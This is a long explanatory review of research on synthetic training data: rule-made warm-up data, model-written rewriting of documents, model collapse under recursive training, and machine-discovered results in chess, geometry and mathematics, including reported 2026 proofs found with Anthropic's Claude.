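Resetting the attention layers after the warm-up hurt results the most, for both web text and code. On web text, keeping the feed-forward layers made results worse, the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues found for natural language. Which layers are useful to keep therefore seems to depend on both the warm-up task and the text that follows.

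### A benefit that survives, for another reason

Most of these models were small by current standards. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary data. A warm-up on shuffled brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.4 points at the three smaller sizes. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text made almost no difference.

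The gain persisted with longer training. A 3-billion-parameter model with the warm-up scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while one without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the gain was smaller, averaging 0.6 points, but stayed positive throughout.

Michael Hu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that training on brackets prepares a model for grammar, since sentences also have parts nested inside other parts. If so, a warmed-up model should be better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model size and training data, and grammar improved by more than the variation during training in only one. But the models got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text in all 12, and by more than that variation in seven. They conclude that the warm-up teaches models to retrieve information from far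 back in a text.

They support this by comparing tasks. At 3 billion parameters, training on brackets raised the average score by 1.3 points and training on cellular automata raised it by 1.2, although the automata have no nested structure. Training on a task that involved removing duplicates lowered the score by 7.2 points. The researchers suggest that this task only requires a model to know whether a symbol has appeared before, not where.

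That explanation fits the earlier results poorly. Removing duplicates was one of the best tasks in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. On the test with 30 labelled values, keeping only the attention layers from the warm-up raised accuracy from 11% to 89%, while keeping the whole network raised it to only 19%. The task can evidently teach useful attention, but the other layers learn something that interferes. Yamaguchi and colleagues kept those layers too, after a warm-up of about a billion tokens, 500 times as many as Jiang and colleagues needed for web text. This may be why the task did so much damage in their experiments, though neither study tested it.

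### A challenge from better baselines

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with cellular automata and found that the warm-up lowered perplexity by 5.4%. They then changed only one setting, reducing the spread of the random numbers that initially represent each token from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the warm-up no longer made any difference.

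They also asked whether a warm-up is worth the computing power it uses. In their experiments, using part of a fixed budget for rule-made data never gave lower loss on natural language than using it all for natural language. This held for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, and even when they had only 100 million tokens of real text, where repeating that text worked better than any of the rule-made data.

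Adding the warm-up on top of the normal budget helped models with only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the advantage over the best baseline was gone by a billion tokens.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who didn't vary the starting values. One group emphasized loss and the other benchmark scores, and Yamaguchi and colleagues used larger models. But Stern and colleagues found few gains on benchmarks either. Repeating the 3-billion-parameter experiment with several sets of starting values would help resolve the disagreement. Until then, figures such as a 45% saving in web text are best read as savings compared with one particular baseline.

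### Three explanations

One explanation is that a warm-up merely gives training a better starting point. The experiment with different starting values supports this, since changing the random numbers helped at least as much as the automata did. However, the benefit depends on more than the size of the parameters. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the parameters within each layer of their small models, which kept their sizes but not their arrangement, accuracy dropped sharply.

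Another explanation is that the warm-up builds circuits, small mechanisms that the model later reuses for language. An example is the induction head, a part of an attention layer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many heads that perform the matching step in warmed-up models as in randomly initialized ones. But ordinary pretraining also produces induction heads, so it would be more informative to compare models with and without the warm-up after both had trained on text.

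If models reused the circuits, they should also keep some of their skill at the warm-up task. But Stern and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting brackets and automata as soon as training on ordinary text began. The same thing happened after a warm-up on computer code, which shares most of its tokens with ordinary text. This suggests that the models weren't just learning to stop expecting symbols that no longer appeared. Mixing the rule-made data in throughout training preserved the skill but didn't significantly improve the model's language. *Logic Before Language* (2026), however, reports that a warm-up on formal logical derivations left differences in a model's internal representations that lasted through 100 billion tokens of text.

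The third explanation is that the warm-up makes a model more likely to use what came earlier in the text. The results on repeating nouns favour this explanation over the one based on grammar. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. They warmed up models on sequences from a thousand random recurrent networks, which compute each symbol from a running summary of the earlier ones, and then trained them on text in which some passages were random tokens. With 15% noise, a warmed-up model with a billion parameters needed 49% less text than an ordinary one to reach the same loss.

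Sequences that copied only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples gave almost none of this benefit, so it came from longer patterns. The warmed-up models began to filter out noise only during training on the noisy text, when they gradually put less attention on random tokens while predicting other random tokens. This suggests that the warm-up changed how the models learned later, rather than giving them a finished circuit for filtering noise.

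An even more direct test leaves natural language out of training altogether. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on synthetic sequences and then tested on natural language in its prompt. Anything such a model learns about the language must come from the prompt.

Of the three explanations, attention to context best accounts for which tasks help and which tests improve. It also fits the results from different starting values, because a well-initialized model may learn to attend to context from ordinary text if it has enough.

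### Where the facts come from

Training on data generated from brackets and automata teaches a model no facts about the world, even when it improves later training. Rule-generated mathematics is a partial exception, because geometry problems like those used to train AlphaGeometry contain real theorems.

The altered documents didn't add to the student's general knowledge either. After fine-tuning, its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.9% to 18.7%, while its score on a set of abstract visual puzzles rose from 47.4% to 63.8%.

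Training on rule-made data that contains no chemistry can help a model learn to predict a chemical property. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to reverse strings of letters, such as BCAFED into DEFACB. They then trained it on the structures of 250,000 molecules, and finally on about 4,000 molecules with known lipophilicity, which is how readily a substance dissolves in fats rather than water. On new molecules, its average error was 4.8% lower than when the reversals were skipped. Pretraining on about 100 million molecules, with no reversals, lowered the error by 5.4%.

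On a data set of only 642 molecules, reversal gave no clear benefit, and the four other warm-up tasks increased the average error. For most tasks, too long a warm-up also hurt results. Reversal contains no chemistry, so where it helped, the model learned about lipophilicity from the 4,000 measured molecules, and the warm-up helped it make better use of them.

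## Text that models write for models: rewriting, self-training and collapse

To learn facts about the world, a model needs documents that state them. A small set of documents is often not enough, because a model may have to see a fact hundreds or thousands of times, in varied forms, before learning it. A company's manuals or the only textbook on a new area of mathematics won't repeat each fact that often. One solution is to have a language model write much more text based on those documents.

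### Turning 265 books into 455 million tokens

Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tried this with 265 articles and short books, including science fiction and journalism, which came to 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has three steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its main entities, such as people, objects and concepts. For "Defining Decay Down", David Plotz's article about American dentistry, the list includes fluoride and enamel.
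2. The model receives the document again with two or three of the entities, and writes about how they are related in it.
3. The researchers train a second model on the results, mixed with some ordinary web text.

The second step can produce a lot of text, since a list of 30 entities gives 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the originals contained. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on these tokens, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions that named the article and its author, on which guessing would score 25%.

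| Model | Text available while answering | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5% |
| Llama trained on the original texts | None | 38.2% |
| Llama trained on EntiGraph text | None | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Passages found by a search program | 60.4% |
| Llama trained on EntiGraph text | Passages found by a search program | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 | The whole document | 86.1% |

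Further training on the original texts made Llama slightly worse. The researchers suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts harmed its general command of English, and that the texts stated each fact in too few ways. The second explanation fits the result with invented biographies, where restating facts in varied ways made them usable.

Training Llama on EntiGraph's synthetic text gave 80% of the improvement that it got from having the passages at hand. Training on simple paraphrases helped much less. Each tenfold increase in EntiGraph text added roughly the same number of percentage points, though the researchers expect the gains to level off eventually.

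### Where the added content comes from

By the data processing inequality, the synthetic text can't contain more information about the books than the books and GPT-4's training data do. The researchers think EntiGraph mainly rearranges what is in the books. Suppose one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C. A model trained on both may learn the two connections without learning how A relates to C. When GPT-4 has to write about A and C together, it works out the connection and states it. The synthetic text can add such connections only until it covers every pair that the books connect, so the researchers expect the improvement to level off.

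GPT-4 is a stronger model than Llama 3 8B, so it might also have passed on its own knowledge. To check this, the researchers used a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to generate 334 million tokens in the same way. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's text, but it rose just as quickly as more text was added. This is good evidence that the method doesn't require a stronger model to generate the text, although the lower accuracy shows that using one helps.

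When Llama repeats a relation that GPT-4 worked out and wrote down, it reaches only grade 1. Llama may have done more in one example, where it compared Plotz's writing about dentistry with his writing about the film *Fight Club*, even though no synthetic document covered more than one article.

Mistakes by the model that writes the text also enter the training data. When the researchers checked 150 sentences, about half were matters of opinion and nearly all the rest were accurate. They warn that a research paper would probably lead to more errors than these fairly simple source texts did. "Accurate" here means faithful to the source, and one source is a fictional story about a circus touring the inner planets. EntiGraph makes the story's contents as easy to recall as the dentistry article's.

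In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2026), the writing model also chooses how to study each document, for example by making a timeline or composing a song about a list of prizewinners. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on obscure facts from Wikipedia. It answered 7% of the questions correctly before this training, 16% after repeated training on the articles and 26% after training on paraphrases. After training on text produced with the model's own study methods, it answered 66% correctly, the same as the original model with the article in its prompt.

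On a test about company accounts, which included reasoning questions, the trained model scored at most 27%, while the untrained model scored 44% when given the documents. Rewriting makes facts much easier to recall, but a model still often reasons better about a document it is given. Recall also fell when Lin and colleagues added many more articles, until they raised the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) and mixed in more ordinary text. One of the poorly performing models named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of a prize he had won in another year.

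### Doing without a stronger writer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, used no stronger model to write the text. Their method has three steps:

1. A program finds pairs of related documents in the pretraining data, such as a scientific paper and computer code that implements it.
2. The researchers take a model pretrained on that data and train it further to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
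3. The model writes new documents based on ones sampled from the whole collection, and the researchers train a fresh model on the real and synthetic text together.

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it doesn't directly teach a model how one document relates to another. The second step teaches these relations directly, and the synthetic text passes on what the model learned.

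Within each experiment, the researchers trained all the models on the same total amount of text. The baseline model saw a limited set of real documents 20 times. An "oracle" model had far more distinct real text, with 200 billion tokens instead of 10 billion in the smallest experiment and 482 billion instead of 50 billion in the larger ones. The accuracy figures are averages over six sets of questions.

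| Model size and training length | Repeated real text | Real and synthetic text | Much more real text | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% | 48% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% | 58% |

The gains are about one percentage point in the longer runs, which is less impressive than the shares. But the improvement appeared in all three experiments, and it can't be explained by a stronger model writing the text. The researchers used a small outside model only to judge which documents were similar.

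Here too, computation makes existing information more useful without adding new information. The researchers attribute the benefit to weaknesses in how current models learn, such as the reversal failure. A model that recognized the connections between documents by itself would benefit less.

Automated checks found factual errors in 1.8% of the real documents, but in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smallest experiment, 8.7% in the next and 6.5% with the largest model. In one example, the source was a discussion of San Diego coffeehouses that complained about the coffee-making at Café Lestat. The synthetic version called the café a stand-out and praised its baristas. It also said that almost half of the city's coffee shops were on University Avenue, a claim that doesn't appear in the quoted part of the source. Models trained on such text still did better on average, but that doesn't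 help someone who asks about a detail the synthetic text got wrong.

### Keeping the writer faithful

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tried to prevent such errors. Their system, SynPro, uses a model with about a billion parameters to rephrase each document and turn it into other formats, such as questions with answers. Reinforcement learning rewards this generator for clear writing, faithfulness to the source and text that the model being pretrained has not yet learned. When that model stops improving, the researchers update the generator and produce more text.

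They gave each model a tenth of the text usually recommended for its size. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests.

| Model size | Repeated real text | SynPro | Unlimited real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion parameters | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

The researchers estimate that SynPro was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much real text as repetition was. The two larger models even slightly outperformed models trained without repeating any documents.

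Yu and Xiong say that the comparison with unlimited real text is not like for like, because the model that wrote the training text had already been pretrained and other models helped to judge its work. The question format may also have prepared the models for the tests, which all consist of questions or short choices. One of the largest improvements over unlimited real text was on a common-sense test, where the 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 45.9% instead of 40.6%. The results therefore show that repetition leaves a lot of useful material unlearned, but not that rewritten text is generally better than new text.

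When the researchers asked the original writer to reformat documents, only 34.8% of its results were faithful, and 57.0% had answers that were wrong or that the source didn't support. Training the writer to be faithful raised the faithful share to 96.1%. Without the reward for faithfulness, the 400-million-parameter model gained only about half as much over repetition.

### Learning from unprompted output

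A model can also train on its own text without any source document. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write about 5 million tokens with no prompt, then fine-tuned them on that text without removing errors. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters got better at reasoning, mathematics and programming, although some of its gains in mathematics later disappeared. A Llama model with a billion parameters improved slightly on reading and multiple-choice tests, didn't improve at mathematics and got worse at programming.

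The small Qwen model benefited most from its own text, followed by text from a larger model in the same series, then text from a newer and more capable Qwen model, and finally text from Llama. If the text were supplying missing knowledge, the more capable models should have been better sources. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that this training strengthens abilities the model already has. However, they used a single round of gentle fine-tuning, and repeating the process many times can weaken those abilities.

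### How variety disappears

Model collapse occurs even in one of the simplest statistical models. Suppose real measurements follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ², a measure of how spread out they are. A program draws n measurements, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these to define a new bell curve. It discards the measurements, draws n new ones from the new curve, and repeats the process.

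The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. The sample mean is always at least as central to the sample as the true mean is, so this estimate is slightly too low on average:

E[estimated variance] = (1 − 1/n)σ²

After k rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵏσ². With n = 100, each round removes only 1% of the remaining variance, but after 100 rounds about 37% of the original is left.

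Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias but doesn't prevent collapse. Each round still multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If the factor were 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, one round of each would leave only 75% of the variance. With n = 100, the average variance after 100 rounds is unchanged, but a typical run keeps only about 36% of its original variance, and a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance approaches zero with probability 1.

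Rare things can disappear much sooner. Suppose one in every 1,000 mineral finds in a region is orientite. A log of 1,000 finds then has a 37% chance of containing no orientite. A model that perfectly imitates a log without orientite will never produce it, and neither will any later model trained only on that model's output.

Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has very little variety. They attribute collapse to errors that build up over the generations. These errors come from the limited number of samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and training methods that don't find the best fit.

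They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole data set, and trained the next model on that. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. Performance declined much less when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. The method of generating text searched for highly probable continuations, which may have made the decline worse.

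### Replacing data or adding to it

Developers have little reason to delete their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive language models in two ways, either replacing the old data with the latest model's output or adding that output to all the earlier data. They used models with 9 to 125 million parameters and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When they replaced the data, the loss on test stories rose from one generation to the next, and by the eighth a story included the made-up word "possibilitant". When they added to the data, the loss stayed level or fell.

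Accumulating data also provides more training text, so the researchers tested purely synthetic data sets that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which shows that keeping the original data matters. The original "real" data, TinyStories, was itself written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A mathematical analysis of simple linear models shows the same pattern. Take the error from fitting the first model as one unit. With replacement, every round adds another unit, so the error after ten rounds is 10. With accumulation, the limit on the error after k rounds is

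1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

which is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65. With purely synthetic data that grows at the same rate, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum is only 2.93 after ten rounds, but it has no upper limit.

Accumulation didn't solve the problem completely. In image models trained on faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated pictures.

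### A dispute about what counts as collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this result. It shows that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites it as proof that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that keeps growing, and *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for error that stops falling as the amount of data increases. A model whose error stays at 1.5, when the same amount of real data would have lowered it to 0.1, has collapsed only in the second sense. *Position* (2025), a paper about this confusion, finds eight definitions in the literature.

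*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that when synthetic data accumulates, the final model can be worse than one trained only on the real data. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pretrained language models on various mixtures of real and synthetic text and found that performance fell as the synthetic share rose.

SynPro's success is compatible with these findings. Its synthetic text stayed close to particular real documents, and it was compared mainly with repeating a small data set. Developers who have run out of real text must choose between those two options, but developers with plenty of good real text have less to gain from replacing it.

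*Position* estimates that, in a simple model of repeated sampling, the number of generations until only one kind of output is left grows in proportion to the size of the data set. With millions of documents, total collapse would take on the order of millions of generations, so it is no practical threat. Rare facts are much more vulnerable, as the orientite example shows.

### The position in 2026

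Researchers now broadly agree that replacing all real data with generated data leads to collapse, and that keeping the real data prevents the most severe damage. They have not settled how much new real data a model needs when nobody can reliably separate it from generated text on the web. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, answer this question for a program that repeatedly fits a bell curve to data. Each new batch mixes real and generated measurements without labels, and the program fits the curve to everything collected so far.

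If the first batch contains 100 real measurements and all data is kept, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if every later measurement is synthetic. When each new batch replaced the last, only 37% of the variance was left after 100 rounds. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, because synthetic data can't correct an error in the mean that came from an unlucky first batch.

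The program needs fresh real data to reach the true values. For each round, Turgeman and Tirer divide the number of new real measurements by the number of all measurements collected so far. The estimates converge on the true values if and only if the sum of these fractions over all rounds is infinite. If all batches are the same size and 1% of each is real, the fractions add up to roughly 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so even 1% is enough. If the real share of each batch shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number, the sum is finite and some error always remains.

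However, convergence can be extremely slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimated mean improves about as fast as with purely real data. If 90% is synthetic, the average squared error of the estimate after t rounds falls roughly as t^(−0.2), so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds. A small share of real data is reassuring in theory but not much help to a developer who will train only a few generations of models, so finding and removing synthetic text can still be worthwhile.

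The analysis covers a bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance to estimate, whereas language has an enormous number of rare facts. It also assumes that new real measurements are typical of the whole, which text collected from the web may not be. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that biased selection can cause collapse.

Selecting which synthetic data to keep can also help. According to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, repeated training on synthetic data need not cause collapse if an outside verifier, such as a person or a better model, adds information by checking the data. The verifier has to recognize what is true, not just what is typical. A filter that rejected every document about an unfamiliar mineral would remove documents about orientite, which is real, along with those about the invented orrenite.

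## Systems that found results new to everyone

Programs can most easily verify truths that are determined by fixed rules, as in chess or geometry. In these fields, programs have reached grade 4 by finding truths that nobody knew, and some of them trained only on machine-generated data.

### Games that nobody had played

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with a network of random parameters and learned chess from the rules by playing against itself. As Finzi and colleagues point out, it used no human data, so all its training games were invented.

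For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability p and estimates the game's result v, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search program uses the network to look several moves ahead, which produces a better set of move probabilities, π. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result and the sum covers all the legal moves. (The full formula has another small term that discourages large parameters.) If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term is the same kind of loss that language models learn from, with the moves favoured by the search in place of the next word.

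Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero had played 44 million games of chess against itself. The first games were close to random, but the rules still determined who had won, so the network had correct results to learn from. After training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

Some of what AlphaZero learned was also new to expert players. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network that were unusual in human games. After studying examples, four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves in new positions more often than before. Those moves are very well tested, but nobody has proved that they are the best, because a proof would usually take far too much computation.

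### From a random figure to a theorem

In geometry, a program can prove its results. AlphaGeometry, another Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with a symbolic engine, which is a program that applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained the language model from scratch on generated theorems and proofs. They produced each example in five steps:

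1. A program draws a random figure. Suppose it draws a triangle ABC, a line from B that meets AC at a right angle at D, and a line from C that meets AB at a right angle at E. The two lines cross at H.
2. The symbolic engine derives everything it can from the figure. Because of the right angles at D and E, the points A, E, H and D lie on one circle, and B, C, D and E lie on another. Comparing angles in the two circles shows that AH is perpendicular to BC.
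3. The program picks one of these conclusions, such as the last one, and traces it back to the premises and steps it depends on. It discards the rest.
4. The program looks for points that the proof uses but the theorem doesn't mention. The theorem can be stated with A, B, C and H alone, so D and E become "auxiliary constructions", meaning points that a solver has to think of adding.
5. The program writes out the premises, the conclusion and the proof as text, and the language model learns to predict the proof.

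A symbolic engine can reason only about points already in the figure. The number of points that could be added is unlimited, and finding a useful one is often the hardest part of an olympiad problem. The fourth step avoids this search. Because the program starts with a complete figure and removes points from the theorem afterwards, the removed points serve as examples of useful additions.

The researchers generated about 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which had auxiliary constructions. To solve a new problem, the engine derives what it can, and if it gets stuck, the language model suggests another point. On 30 olympiad problems, the engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the language model. The language model was trained on no human proofs, so the generated ones must account for the difference.

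The engine ensured that every proof in the training data was valid. A bad suggestion from the model wastes time, but it can't lead to a false theorem, because the engine still has to derive the conclusion.

Most of the olympiad problems already had human solutions. In a problem from 2004, however, AlphaGeometry's proof did not use one of the premises, so the researchers had a more general theorem than the competition's. Theorems that are both new and true are fairly easy to produce in mathematics. Many of the 100 million generated theorems were probably new to everyone, but few would interest a mathematician.

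### Starting from the answer

A system from Meta applied a similar trick to a question that mathematicians did care about. A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy. If it never increases as a pendulum or other system moves, and meets a few other conditions, the system is stable. Nobody has a general method for finding such functions, but it is easy to choose a function first and build a system to fit it. For example, take V = x² + y² and the system

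dx/dt = −x + y,  dy/dt = −x − y

V then changes at the rate 2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2x² − 2y², which is never positive.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, generated pairs of systems and answers in this way and trained a model to produce the answer from the system. They then tested it on random systems for which nobody had chosen an answer in advance. According to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, the model found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of them, compared with 2.1% for earlier algorithms, though it needed a lot of human guidance. Each correct answer was a fact that wasn't in the training data.

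### Learning from a proof checker

AlphaGeometry's engine handles only geometry. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, covers much more of mathematics. Google DeepMind used Lean for AlphaProof, which, together with an improved AlphaGeometry, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The *Nature* paper about this result dates from November 2025, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

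AlphaProof's training was only partly synthetic. It began with ordinary code and mathematical text, followed by Lean proofs that people had written. A language model then translated about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and trained on the attempts that Lean accepted. Translation errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement and proving or disproving it is still good practice, whereas a false fact about baking temperatures has no such use in training.

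AlphaProof also used invented material while solving the competition's hardest problems. It generated many variants of a problem and trained on them for days before it solved the original.

### The results of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which describe how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all of them, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros, lie on a single vertical line. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude tried more than 600 approaches to the problem without success, according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*. Claude did make progress on the easier question of what share of the zeros can be proven to lie on the line. Anthropic reported that it raised this share from 41.6% to 67.2%, but did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.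 The mathematician Youness Lamzouri then confirmed the result by a more intuitive method and extended it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof found with Claude. NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle* quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the work towards the right approach before Claude took over. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after checking four things:

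- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem proved in the code is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

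The first and third checks matter because a proof checker would also accept a valid proof of a statement slightly different from the theorem people wanted.

A proof could also be invalid because it assumes what it is supposed to prove. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but the verdicts came from the proof checkers, which other people also ran. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that these checkers apply logical rules literally and have little in common with a statistical language model.

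Anthropic's models also settled two other old questions by finding counterexamples. In July, Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial function can always be reversed by another polynomial function. Checking the counterexample takes little more than algebra. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg's view that the result "tells us essentially nothing", because machines are naturally good at searching through polynomials. That is a fair criticism of how much the result explains, but the result was still new and correct.

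In December, Anthropic published a five-page negative answer to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which transform every point of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on a complex, separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. According to the website *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026), an internal model constructed an operator with no such subspace, and proof checkers accepted a formal version of the proof.

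### What synthetic data can take credit for

These results show that language models can produce knowledge that was in no training document, but the published evidence doesn't establish whether invented training material made the results possible.

Anthropic trains on synthetic data. Its 2025 system card for Claude 4, a document about the models' training and safety, lists data generated inside the company as one of several sources but doesn't give its share. Kutasov and colleagues describe training Claude on invented stories that they wrote to improve its conduct, not its mathematics. The announcements and checks of the Riemann proof cover how people verified it, but not how Claude was trained. Anthropic declined to comment on the proof, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*.

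In the same article, Sutherland notes that the proof builds on decades of research into the hypothesis and formal mathematics. Claude also had Alpöge's guidance. To measure how much synthetic data contributed, someone would therefore have to train a similar model without it and compare the two on problems of this kind.

AlphaZero and AlphaGeometry produced less impressive results, but they are better evidence on this question because machines generated all their training data. AlphaProof shows how the same approach can work alongside human text. Practice on machine-checked problems probably also contributed to Claude's ability, but this is a guess based on how similar systems work.

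Model-written text can help during the search as well as in training. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. A model can reread such pages in its prompt and build on them.

### Models that have read only old books

All the successes so far concern facts that a program can derive. It is harder to test whether a model can discover something about the physical world, because the training text of current models describes most known discoveries. One way to avoid this problem is to train a model only on text written before a particular discovery.

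Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model limited to what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, as *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026. Einstein completed the theory in 1915. In 1911 he had predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the value the finished theory gives, so a model that only repeated the best physics of 1911 would get this wrong.

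Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model of roughly the right period. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. Fine-tuning on questions and answers written by a modern model could have introduced modern knowledge, so the researchers used answers made up of words from the old texts, plus a short list of function words.

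They asked the models about historical events from 1700 to 2025 to check whether later knowledge had leaked in. The table shows how often each model gave correct information about an event beyond what the question contained. It includes two models from other groups for comparison.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
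| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The leak may be larger than it looks, because TypewriterLM could recall only a fifth of the events it was supposed to know. If it recalls leaked events equally well, about 3% of later events are in its training data. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the library had catalogued by the year of their first issue. Hassabis's test would be invalid if the training data included even one volume from the 1920s that explained relativity.

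The model is also far too weak to take it. On a set of difficult school science questions, most with four options, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%. The researchers see this as evidence of "nontrivial reasoning ability" because GPT-2 XL, an early model trained on modern text, did about as well, but both scores were close to what guessing would give. The training text is a further obstacle. Much of the physics and mathematics that Einstein relied on was published in German, French or Italian, and papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of the collection.

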